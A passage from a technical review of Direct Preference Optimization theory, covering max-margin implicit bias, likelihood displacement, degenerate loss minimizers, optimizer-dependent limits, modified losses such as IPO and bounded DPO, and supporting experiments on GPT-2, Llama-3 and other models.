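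The growing norm also makes the held-out loss a poor measure of progress. If the maximum-margin direction gets even one held-out example wrong, the logistic loss on the held-out data eventually grows like log t, because the model gets that example wrong by an increasing amount. In an image classifier example from Soudry and colleagues, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. Similarly, the DPO loss on held-out pairs can rise while the model ranks more of them correctly.

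### What the limit means for a policy

The theorem concerns classifiers, but it applies exactly to DPO if the policy is log-linear, meaning that

π(y | x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ·φ(x, y′))

where φ(x, y) is a fixed feature vector for each response. In the margin, the normalizing sums cancel:

m_i = (θ − θ_ref)·[φ(x_i, y_c) − φ(x_i, y_r)]

DPO is then logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected feature vectors, each multiplied by β. If the preferences are separable, θ grows without bound and its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction of these differences. Neither β nor the reference policy affects this direction, because β rescales all the differences equally and the theorem holds from any starting point.

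The effect on the policy can be derived from the theorem, though Soudry and colleagues do not state it. The odds between two responses y and y′ to the same prompt are exp(θ·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]). Because θ grows like ŵ log t, these odds grow or shrink like t raised to the power ŵ·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]. The response that scores highest along ŵ therefore ends up with all the probability, and entropy goes to zero, unless several responses tie for the highest score. This holds even for prompts that are not in the preference data. The chosen response in each training pair is guaranteed to score higher than the rejected one, but not higher than every other response.

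Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with features (2, 1) for the chosen one, (2, 0) for the rejected one and (−2, 3) for a third that appears in no pair. Training starts from the reference policy at θ = (1, 0). The chosen and rejected features differ by (0, 1), so every step moves θ in that direction, and after some time θ = (1, s). The three scores are then 2 + s, 2 and −2 + 3s, and the margin is s.

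| Margin s | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.554 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.513 |

The margin rises and the loss falls throughout, but the chosen response gains probability only until s = 1.1 and then loses it, so a run stopped at s = 1 would look successful. Up to that peak, the chosen response takes probability mainly from the rejected one. Once the rejected response has little probability left to lose, the chosen response loses probability to the third response, whose score rises three times as fast.

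In this example, the reversal happens without extreme optimization. At β = 0.1, the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.51 by the time the third response has 98 percent of the probability. The theorem is needed only to show that the process never changes direction.

The limit would change if raters also preferred the chosen response to the third one. The dataset would then contain a second difference vector, (4, −2), and the maximum-margin direction would point along (0.75, 1). Along this direction, the chosen response scores 2.5 and the other two score 1.5 each, so the chosen response ends up with all the probability. In a language model, however, there are far too many possible responses for raters to compare each with the chosen one.

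Movement toward a response outside the data can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example of three responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), in which the best response is missing from the preference data. DPO can raise that response's probability while lowering those of both responses in the data. For instance, if raters prefer the middle response to one of the ends, training toward the middle response favours the opposite end even more. The paper offers this as an explanation of how DPO can improve a model while making both trained responses less likely.

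DPO can also make a policy worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a policy with three responses and a single parameter for which DPO favours the second-best response and lowers the average reward. The preferences in this example are noisy draws from a Bradley–Terry model, so the harm does not depend on separable data. Whether the response that gains probability is better or worse than the chosen one depends on the features, and a developer cannot determine this from the loss on the training pairs.

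### Which pairs GPT-2 keeps learning from

A language model is not log-linear in its parameters. Sasaki and Sato, in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting parameters. Each pair then has a feature vector Φ_i, equal to β times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response, both computed before training. These vectors have more than 100 million entries, but the problem is again logistic regression. For very small steps, the total change in the parameters after time T is

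Δθ(T) = Σ_i A_i(T) Φ_i

where A_i(T) is the sum over time of the factor σ(−βm_i) that scales pair i's gradient. If the data are separable, Soudry and colleagues' theorem says that the A_i of support pairs grow without limit and that those of all other pairs become negligible in comparison. Since the A_i depend only on the margins, anyone can track them during an ordinary training run.

Sasaki and Sato did this for 1,000 pairs. They trained two sizes of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They also trained two instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for only three epochs, on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the judgments. The table gives the share of the total weight held by the top 10 percent of pairs, which would be 10 percent if all pairs had equal weights.

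| Model | Epoch 1 | Later measurement | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The weights concentrate, as the theory predicts, but they would also concentrate if the parameters were heading somewhere other than the maximum-margin direction. The factor σ(−βm_i) falls toward zero for any pair that the model has learned to separate widely, so the logistic loss produces some concentration as soon as a model learns some pairs faster than others. After two epochs, the large models' top pairs had about the same share of the weight as GPT-2's had after 1,000 epochs. That probably reflects how quickly a large model fits most of 1,000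 pairs, since a direction that converges like 1/log t could hardly be near its limit after two epochs.

There can also be many support pairs. If all the Φ_i had the same length and were orthogonal, every pair would be a support pair and the weights would stay equal forever. Sasaki and Sato prove that there are at most λ/γ² support pairs, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the Φ_i and γ is the maximum margin. This bound is informative only if it is well below the number of pairs. On a smaller set of 100 HH-RLHF pairs, the bound was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

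This calculation is better evidence than the concentration of weights, though for a narrower claim. The real network's displacement during training had a positive inner product with all 100 initial feature vectors. The pairs were therefore separable in the linear approximation, as the theorem assumes. The nonlinear network had also moved in a direction that would be good for every pair, judging by the initial gradients alone.

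This was not necessarily the maximum-margin direction. To test whether it was, one could compare the smallest margin along the actual displacement with the largest minimum margin achievable in any direction. Sasaki and Sato did not compute the largest minimum margin, but for 100 pairs it requires only a modest optimization over the matrix of inner products they already had. If the ratio of the first margin to the second rose toward 1 between epochs 100 and 1,000, that would be direct evidence for the theorem's limit.

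If at most 14 percent of the 1,000 pairs were support pairs, as in the smaller set, the top 10 percent would hold at least 71 percent of the weight in the limit. After 1,000 epochs, GPT-2's top pairs held only 40 to 44 percent. The larger dataset may have proportionally more support pairs, or 1,000 epochs may still be early on a logarithmic scale.

### Both responses become less likely

In the run on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato also recorded the average log-probabilities that GPT-2 Medium assigned to the two responses:

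| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap kept widening, as it should if margins grow without bound. It grew by 42 between epochs 1 and 100 and by 75 between epochs 100 and 1,000, which is slower than linear growth but faster than logarithmic growth with a fixed coefficient. Sasaki and Sato do not report the optimizer, the learning rate or β, so one cannot compare this growth with the formula for a single pair.

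Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the chosen responses lost 61 units of log-probability, so a typical one became about 10²⁶ times less likely. The rejected responses lost 178. The chosen responses lost 33 units by epoch 100 and another 28 by epoch 1,000, so the fall did not reverse during the run. This is likelihood displacement on the training pairs themselves, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy that is converging to the chosen responses. If each chosen response scored highest along the limiting direction, its log-probability would eventually have to rise toward zero.

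These averages do not show which responses gained probability. The chosen responses started with an average log-probability of −247, or a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Almost all of the policy's probability was therefore on other responses both before and after training, and the decline in the chosen responses added a negligible amount to them. A single response might have taken over, as in the three-response example, or probability might have spread over many fluent alternatives or many poor ones. The first outcome would support the prediction of near-deterministic outputs, and the others would not. Telling them apart would require sampling from the trained model or measuring its entropy. Some chosen responses may also have become more likely even though the average over the 100 pairs fell.

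Pairs influence one another even when each is easy to fit on its own. Xu and colleagues write the growth of pair j's margin under gradient flow as

dm_j/dt = (β/N) Σ_i σ(−βm_i) · (v_j·v_i)

where v_i is the current gradient of pair i's margin and N is the number of pairs. Once pair j has a large margin, its own term in the sum is tiny, and the pairs with small margins decide what happens to it. If their gradients point against v_j, its margin shrinks. In the linear model such a reversal must be temporary, because all margins eventually go to infinity. In a real network, the v_i change during training and this guarantee disappears.

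### How long the linear approximation can last

The theorem requires the parameters to move infinitely far, but a linear approximation is most reliable near its starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study how far fine-tuned models depart from such an approximation. They use a squared loss and add a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. Without the penalty, their bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. The penalty keeps the distance bounded, but their bound on the difference between the outputs of the real and linear models still grows with time. These are upper limits, so the actual error may be much smaller. They also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did not always behave linearly.

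With DPO, the penalty would keep the parameters near their starting values, where the approximation is plausible. But it would also give the loss a finite minimum, so the margins could not grow without limit and the theorem would not apply.

Whether the linear approximation holds also depends on the loss. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) compares earlier results for squared and exponential losses on networks whose initial parameters are scaled up. As the scale increases, the approximation becomes accurate throughout training with a squared loss, but only up to any fixed time with an exponential loss, which has the same tail as the logistic loss. At any finite scale, a network trained forever on the exponential loss leaves the linear regime and approaches a different kind of solution. This solution still maximizes a margin relative to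 the size of the network's parameters, but the features have changed during training.

A network can take extremely long to leave the linear regime. Moroshko and colleagues show this for diagonal linear networks, a toy model in which each input passes through a chain of multiplications. The training loss at which the network leaves this regime shrinks exponentially in a power of the initial scale, and some of the limits appear only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At moderate scales and realistic losses, their simulations matched neither the linear limit nor the other one. A language model trained for 1,000 epochs may likewise be in a regime that neither limit describes.

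Sasaki and Sato linearize only the margins of the training pairs. Concluding that the policy concentrates on the response with the highest score requires a stronger assumption, that the approximation also holds for every other response, including those the starting model almost never produces. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so the most extreme scores may belong to long and unusual texts, for which a linear approximation is least reliable. The log-linear example shows that DPO can concentrate probability on a response outside the data, but it does not show which response this would be in GPT-2.

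### The optimizer changes the limit

Even in a linear model, the maximum-margin direction depends on how one measures the length of w. Gradient descent converges to the direction that maximizes the margin relative to Euclidean length. According to Soudry and colleagues' experiments, neither momentum nor computing each update from a random subset of the data appears to change this. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam with a decaying learning rate instead maximizes the margin relative to the largest entry of w. Adam moves every parameter at roughly the same speed, whether its gradient is small or large.

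The choice of optimizer can determine which response the policy converges to, even with the same data, loss and starting point. Suppose the chosen response has features (2, 1), the rejected response has (0, 0) and a third response has (0, 4). Gradient descent moves the parameters along the difference between the chosen and rejected features, (2, 1). The three responses then score 5, 0 and 4, so the policy converges to the chosen response. Adam moves both parameters equally, along (1, 1). The scores are then 3, 0 and 4, so the policy converges to the third response.

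Because Adam adds a small constant ε to its denominator, its eventual limit on separable data is the Euclidean one. Fan and Szepesvári calculate how long this takes. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps, which is about 340 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. By then, however, w is long and points in a direction that is nearly optimal for the largest-entry measure. Since later growth is only logarithmic in the sum of the learning rates, turning w toward the Euclidean direction takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the number is exponential. For any feasible run under the conditions they analyze, the temporary direction is therefore more relevant than the final one.

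These results assume that each update uses the whole dataset. When Adam processes one example at a time, the denominator averages the squares of individual gradients instead of squaring their average, which changes the relative speeds of the parameters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* characterizes the limit of an idealized version of this procedure as the maximum-margin solution under a measure of length that depends on the data. In an experiment on 10 random points in 50 dimensions, full-batch Adam approached the largest-entry solution, while the one-at-a-time version settled on a direction closer to the Euclidean one. Preference training uses batches of intermediate size, so the theory does not establish which measure applies. The measure can also differ for other optimizers. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that Muon, which orthogonalizes the update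 to each weight matrix, maximizes a margin under the spectral norm if the orthogonalization is exact.

For deep networks, Adam may not have a single limit. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyzes networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. When the learning rate is constant or decays slowly (any constant rate qualifies in networks of more than two layers), the loss falls so fast that old gradients continue to matter in Adam's running averages. The relative step sizes of the parameters then settle at values that depend on the path of training. The paper proves that in deep linear networks, no convex measure of length describes Adam's limiting direction for all datasets and starting points. In the simplest such networks, changing only the initial parameters produces a continuum of limiting directions on one two-point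 dataset.

Transformers do not satisfy the scaling condition exactly, and the analysis leaves out ε. But if something similar holds for language models, two models that start from different pretrained weights and fit the same preference pairs perfectly could favour different responses, even to the prompts in those pairs. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, would change the limit more fundamentally. Gronich and Vardi cite earlier work showing that the limit points of AdamW with weight decay satisfy the conditions for minimizing the loss under a cap on the largest parameter. Under such a cap, a linear model's margins are finite even on separable data, and its policy gives every response some probability.

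## Pairs compared only once: which policies minimize the loss

The policies that minimize the DPO loss depend on how often raters compare the same pair of responses. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, and some policies that minimize the loss on such data almost never produce a chosen response. Training could end at these policies, but in the model where they are easiest to derive, gradient descent does not converge to them.

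### A certain preference implies an infinite reward gap

If raters always prefer y_c to y_r, the Bradley–Terry reward difference between them is infinite. Under the optimal policy, the odds of y_r against y_c are the reference odds times exp(−(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))/β), so these odds are zero for any β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

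The data can look unanimous even if people are not. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three raters will all agree 52 percent of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. RLHF has the same problem in principle. Unlike DPO, though, it uses a separate reward model, and Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularize this model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards.

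*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* attributes the problem to how RLHF and DPO scale preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both effectively maximize the log-odds of winning, so raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. IPO instead maximizes the win probability itself, measured against a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy with regularization strength τ can change the reference policy's odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ).

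With two responses, a uniform reference and unanimous raters, the better response wins three quarters of its comparisons, because half of them are against itself and it wins half of those. The worse one wins a quarter. IPO then gives the better response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 at any regularization strength.

Azar and colleagues also trained a policy over three responses, each with its own logit, for 18,000 steps of Adam. The data compared each pair once: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. DPO put all the probability on *a* at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when regularization was strong.

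Fisch and colleagues point out an odd side effect of IPO's fixed target. If the data contain only two comparisons, in which a beats b and b beats c, IPO separates a from c by twice its target margin. Adding a comparison in which a beats c reduces this separation to four thirds of the target, although the new label should increase confidence that a is better than c.

### Policies that minimize the loss but avoid the chosen responses

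Fisch and colleagues describe all the minimizers of the DPO loss when no response occurs in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter.

The total loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−βm_i)) over all pairs. The margin m_i depends only on the two parameters of pair i, because the normalizing sum cancels. These parameters appear in no other pair's margin, so all the margins can grow at once.

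Each term in the loss is positive and approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. The total can therefore approach zero only if every margin goes to infinity. No policy with finite parameters achieves this, so "minimizer" here means a limit.

Because the reference probabilities are fixed and positive, an infinite margin means that π(y_c)/π(y_r) is infinite. Since π(y_c) cannot exceed 1, π(y_r) must go to zero. Conversely, if every rejected response has probability zero and every chosen response has positive probability, all the ratios are infinite and the loss is at its lower bound.

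The rest of the probability can then go to any response. With 1,000 pairs, a policy could give each chosen response a probability of 10⁻⁹ and put the remaining 0.999999 on one sentence that isn't in the data. The probabilities of the chosen responses can even go to zero, as long as those of the rejected ones go to zero faster. For example, if a chosen response has probability ε and its rejected counterpart has probability ε², their ratio still goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

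The proof does not depend on β, so Fisch and colleagues conclude that β affects only the speed of training, not what it converges to. In the equation for a single pair, for example, the margin at t = 1,000,000 is about 14 with β = 1 and 92 with β = 0.1, and it is still growing in both cases.

Fisch and colleagues consider their setting more realistic than it looks, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. They expect such degeneration in typical datasets unless further regularization is added. The proof does not establish this, because it describes the set of minimizers but not which of them training approaches.

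### Separate logits lead to the chosen responses

For one pair with a separate logit for each response, gradient descent raises z_c at some rate g, lowers z_r at the same rate and leaves the other logits unchanged. Since log π(y_c) = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the derivative of the last term is the probability-weighted average of the logits' rates of change,

d log π(y_c)/dt = g − [π(y_c)g − π(y_r)g] = g[1 − π(y_c) + π(y_r)]

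The bracket is positive as long as the chosen response has a probability below 1, so the chosen response always gains. The same calculation gives −g[1 + π(y_c) − π(y_r)] for the rejected response, which always loses. Any third response changes at the rate −g[π(y_c) − π(y_r)], so it gains while the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one and loses afterwards. For example, if the three probabilities start at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35:

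| Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The third response temporarily receives half of the probability, but never at the expense of the chosen one.

The result extends to the setting of the proof, with many pairs under one softmax. If training uses the whole dataset at each step and starts from the reference policy, all margins start at zero and follow the same equation. Every chosen logit rises by the same amount, and every rejected logit falls by that amount. In the limit, the chosen responses share all the probability in the proportions they had under the reference policy. Gradient descent therefore does not approach the degenerate policies, even though they minimize the loss.

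However, separate logits describe a language model poorly. In the 1,000-epoch GPT-2 run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 and that of the rejected ones by 178. With separate logits and responses this improbable, the chosen responses would instead have risen by about 58 and the rejected ones fallen by the same amount, for the same increase in the gap. Separate logits would also make preference training almost useless, because a chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −247 would remain too rare to be sampled in any feasible run.

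Sharing parameters between responses can reverse the result, as in the three-response example with shared features. Fisch and colleagues analyze a model that has one parameter per word and draws the words of a response independently. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and raters prefer "very good" to "very bad". The word "very" cancels in the margin, so training raises the parameter of "good" and lowers that of "bad":

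| Margin | "very good" | "very bad" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

In general, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, and probability moves to a response repeating the word that best distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The chosen response's probability can rise at first, as it does here. Fisch and colleagues add that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect similar pairs may therefore leave dissimilar ones undertrained.

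### When the optimum is finite

When a pair has labels in both directions, its margin stays finite, as with contradictory flipped labels. If the first response wins a share P of comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a margin of m = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)) and goes to infinity as m goes to ±∞. If raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and every P lies strictly between 0 and 1, the total loss goes to infinity whenever the odds between any two responses do. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite odds, and this minimum is unique because the loss is strictly convex in the differences between logits.

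*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) describes how this optimum depends on β under the Bradley–Terry model. As β increases, the optimum approaches the reference policy. As β goes to zero, it puts all the probability on the response people like best. In this setting, β does what the KL penalty in RLHF is supposed to do.

The condition on P is stricter than necessary. Suppose we change one label in the three-response data above, so that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each pair still has only one label, but the three margins now have to sum to zero. The loss is lowest when all of them are zero, so DPO stays at the reference policy. In general, the optimum is finite and unique unless the responses can be split into two groups where no response in the second ever beats one in the first.

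This condition fails when raters never compare some responses with anything, even if margins are finite. Azar and colleagues give an example for IPO with three responses, of which only two are sampled. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the third's probability. If raters always prefer the first response and τ = 0.1, the ratio is 148 to 1. The probabilities 0.993, 0.007 and 0 minimize the loss, but so do 0.0993, 0.0007 and 0.9. Likelihood displacement is therefore possible even with a finite target. Comparing every response prevents probability from moving to unseen responses, but the policy can still become deterministic. For example, when a beats b and c, and b beats c, all the probability goes to a.

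Real datasets usually lack both contradictory labels and full coverage. Hu and colleagues note that some public human-preference datasets have two responses and one label per prompt, and they show that the minimizers of the DPO loss then don't depend on the reference policy at any positive β. Even datasets with more responses per prompt cover a tiny part of what a model could write. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses HelpSteer in its experiments, where most prompts have at least four responses with separate quality scores. It computes preference probabilities by applying the logistic function to differences between scores, which makes every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

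A finite optimum can also move if developers repeat the procedure with the trained policy as the new reference. Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer the first of two responses, β is 1, and the reference gives the two responses even odds. The optimum is at odds of 3 to 1 in the first round of DPO and 9 to 1 in the second. After ten rounds the odds are 59,049 to 1, although a quarter of raters still prefer the other response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that entropy also goes to zero under IPO when each round uses the previous policy as its reference, if preferences follow a consistent ranking and grow stronger the further apart two responses are ranked. Keeping part of the original reference in each round prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still end up highly concentrated.

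### Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

Several modified losses try to remove the degenerate minimizers. Fisch and colleagues add γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO loss. This is the reverse of the divergence in RLHF: it averages over responses from the reference policy, so it becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to anything the reference might write. For a single pair, setting the derivative with respect to each logit to zero gives

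π(y_c) = π_ref(y_c) + (β/γ)σ(−βm)

π(y_r) = π_ref(y_r) − (β/γ)σ(−βm)

and π = π_ref for every other response. The chosen response gains exactly what the rejected one loses. If the reference probabilities are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, the optimum is about 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. This is the exact optimum for an unrestricted policy. A real model has to estimate the penalty from samples and may not be able to change two responses without changing others.

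*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) compares two other changes. DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_c)/π(y_c)]) from the margin, which penalizes the model for giving the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. Bounded DPO, which the paper proposes, replaces π(y_r) in the margin with the mixture λπ(y_r) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_r). At λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most log 2 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

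The effect is clear from the three policies that had the same DPO loss in the introductory example, where the chosen response started at 0.40. The table gives the modified margins, with λ = 5 for DPOP and 0.5 for bounded DPO:

| | Chosen | DPO | DPOP | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 2.30 | −1.16 | −0.05 |
| Policy C | 0.02 | 2.30 | −12.68 | −2.31 |

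Both changes make Policies B and C worse than the reference policy, which has a margin of zero. But DPOP still allows an infinite margin when the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the chosen response's probability stays at some fixed positive value. For example, a policy incurs no penalty if it leaves the chosen response at 0.40 and moves the rejected response's probability to the third response.

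For bounded DPO with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the only minimizer gives the chosen response a probability of 1. They also prove that if training starts at the reference policy and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response never drops below (1 − λ) times its reference probability. This is because the modified margin stays at or above zero, and the mixture in its denominator is always at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_r). Bounded DPO thus prevents severe displacement, but its minimizer is deterministic and does not depend on the reference policy, which fits poorly with their stated aim of staying close to the reference.

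Their toy experiment has four prompts with four responses each. A small, randomly initialized neural network produces the probabilities, so the responses share parameters. The main text describes one preference pair per prompt, with the other two responses unseen, but the appendix mentions two chosen and two rejected responses. DPO and DPOP raised the probability of some unseen responses, especially for two of the prompts. For one of those two prompts, DPOP left the chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability. Bounded DPO moved probability to the chosen responses, as did DPO with an added supervised loss on them. DPO's failure here is consistent with the derivation for separate logits, because training even a tiny network with shared parameters can follow a different path from the one derived.

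Cho and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1 percent of a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, and those of the rejected responses fell faster. Under DPO with the supervised loss, DPOP and bounded DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses rose. The reported KL divergence from the reference was 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO with the supervised loss, 240 for DPOP and 177 for bounded DPO. Even a divergence of 177 means that a typical response from the policy is about 10⁷⁷ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, although they describe both DPOP and bounded DPO as closely aligned with the reference. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the DPO model kept repeating one line of algebra, while the bounded DPO model found both solutions despite a wrong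 intermediate step. This is a single prompt, and they ran each configuration only once.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation of DPO from RLHF assumes that the reward model's loss has a minimum. Azar and colleagues prove that if it does, DPO and RLHF with the resulting rewards have the same optimal policy, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. They impose this condition to exclude infinite rewards, which arise when separate pairs are each labeled only once.

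Hu and colleagues add that the RLHF and DPO optima can differ once training is constrained, for example by weight decay or early stopping. In a test with three responses, they added the same penalty on the size of the policy's probabilities to both objectives. The two methods found practically the same policy without the penalty, but their policies differed more as the penalty grew. On data with one label per pair, DPO's minimizers therefore don't depend on the reference policy if training is unconstrained, but adding a constraint may mean that DPO no longer solves the RLHF problem.

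Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two objectives are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes each chosen response more likely than the rejected one. The condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward difference divided by β cannot make up for it. DPO can then lower its loss while the policy still makes the rejected response more likely.

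DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when the policy still favours the rejected response, because DPO's margin measures improvement over the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.99, the reward difference is 1 and β is 1. RLHF multiplies the odds of the chosen response by e, which raises its probability to 0.027. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73 percent of labels favour the chosen response, and DPO on those labels has its optimum at a margin of 1, which also gives 0.027. If the pair has only one label, the methods differ because DPO has no finite optimum, as the condition from Azar and colleagues implies. Its margin keeps growing past 4.6, where the chosen response becomes the more likely one, and the probability of that response approaches 1.

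Yang and colleagues also argue that shrinking gradients can trap a policy before it reverses the reference policy's ranking. The problem is worse when the initial gap is larger. The gradient factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 for every pair. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.39 when the margin m reaches 4.6, enough to reverse a gap of 4.6 units of log-probability, and an isolated pair reaches that margin at t ≈ 100. If the reference policy favours a long rejected response by 100 units, the factor falls to 0.00005 before the ranking changes, which takes until t ≈ 2,200,000. Such pairs may partly explain the low ranking accuracy of many published preference-tuned models.

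## Llama-3 trained to refuse: where the lost probability goes

When a chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it, and the DPO loss does not determine which. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their main example, they trained the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and it ended up refusing less than half as often as before. Smaller experiments with one-word answers suggest how this can happen.

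### One prompt with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a model would make a given statement. They trained three base models for one epoch to answer with words such as "Yes" and "Sure" or "No" and "Never", depending on the statement. They then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

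| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Change from start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

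A dash means the chosen word was rarely or never among the three tokens that had gained most by step 100. Training used only one pair and one output token, so neither conflicts between pairs nor response length can explain these falls. The chosen word also lost probability in models without the initial supervised training that other researchers had suggested as a cause.

The largest fall between any two steps can be larger than the change over the whole run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it must have started below about 0.47. It peaked at 0.99 and then fell to 0.03. Nearly all of the lost probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a leading space, which are separate tokens, so the model still gave the same answer.

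The displacement was briefly catastrophic when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, more than that of any other token. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the top three.

In four of the six configurations, the chosen word was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. These runs show that a chosen response can lose much of its probability during training. On average, though, they don't end in likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues define by comparing the model before and after training.

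### When the chosen response loses probability

Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of log π(y_c | x) and log π(y_r | x). A gradient step on one pair changes the parameters by ηβσ(−βm)(g_c − g_r), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the log-probability of each response changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this vector:

Δ log π(y_c | x) ≈ ηβσ(−βm) · (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

Δ log π(y_r | x) ≈ ηβσ(−βm) · (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

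The chosen response therefore loses probability when

g_c·g_r > ‖g_c‖²

For example, if g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (2, 1), their inner product is 2 and the squared length of g_c is 1. Ignoring the common factor, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 3, so the margin grows by 2.

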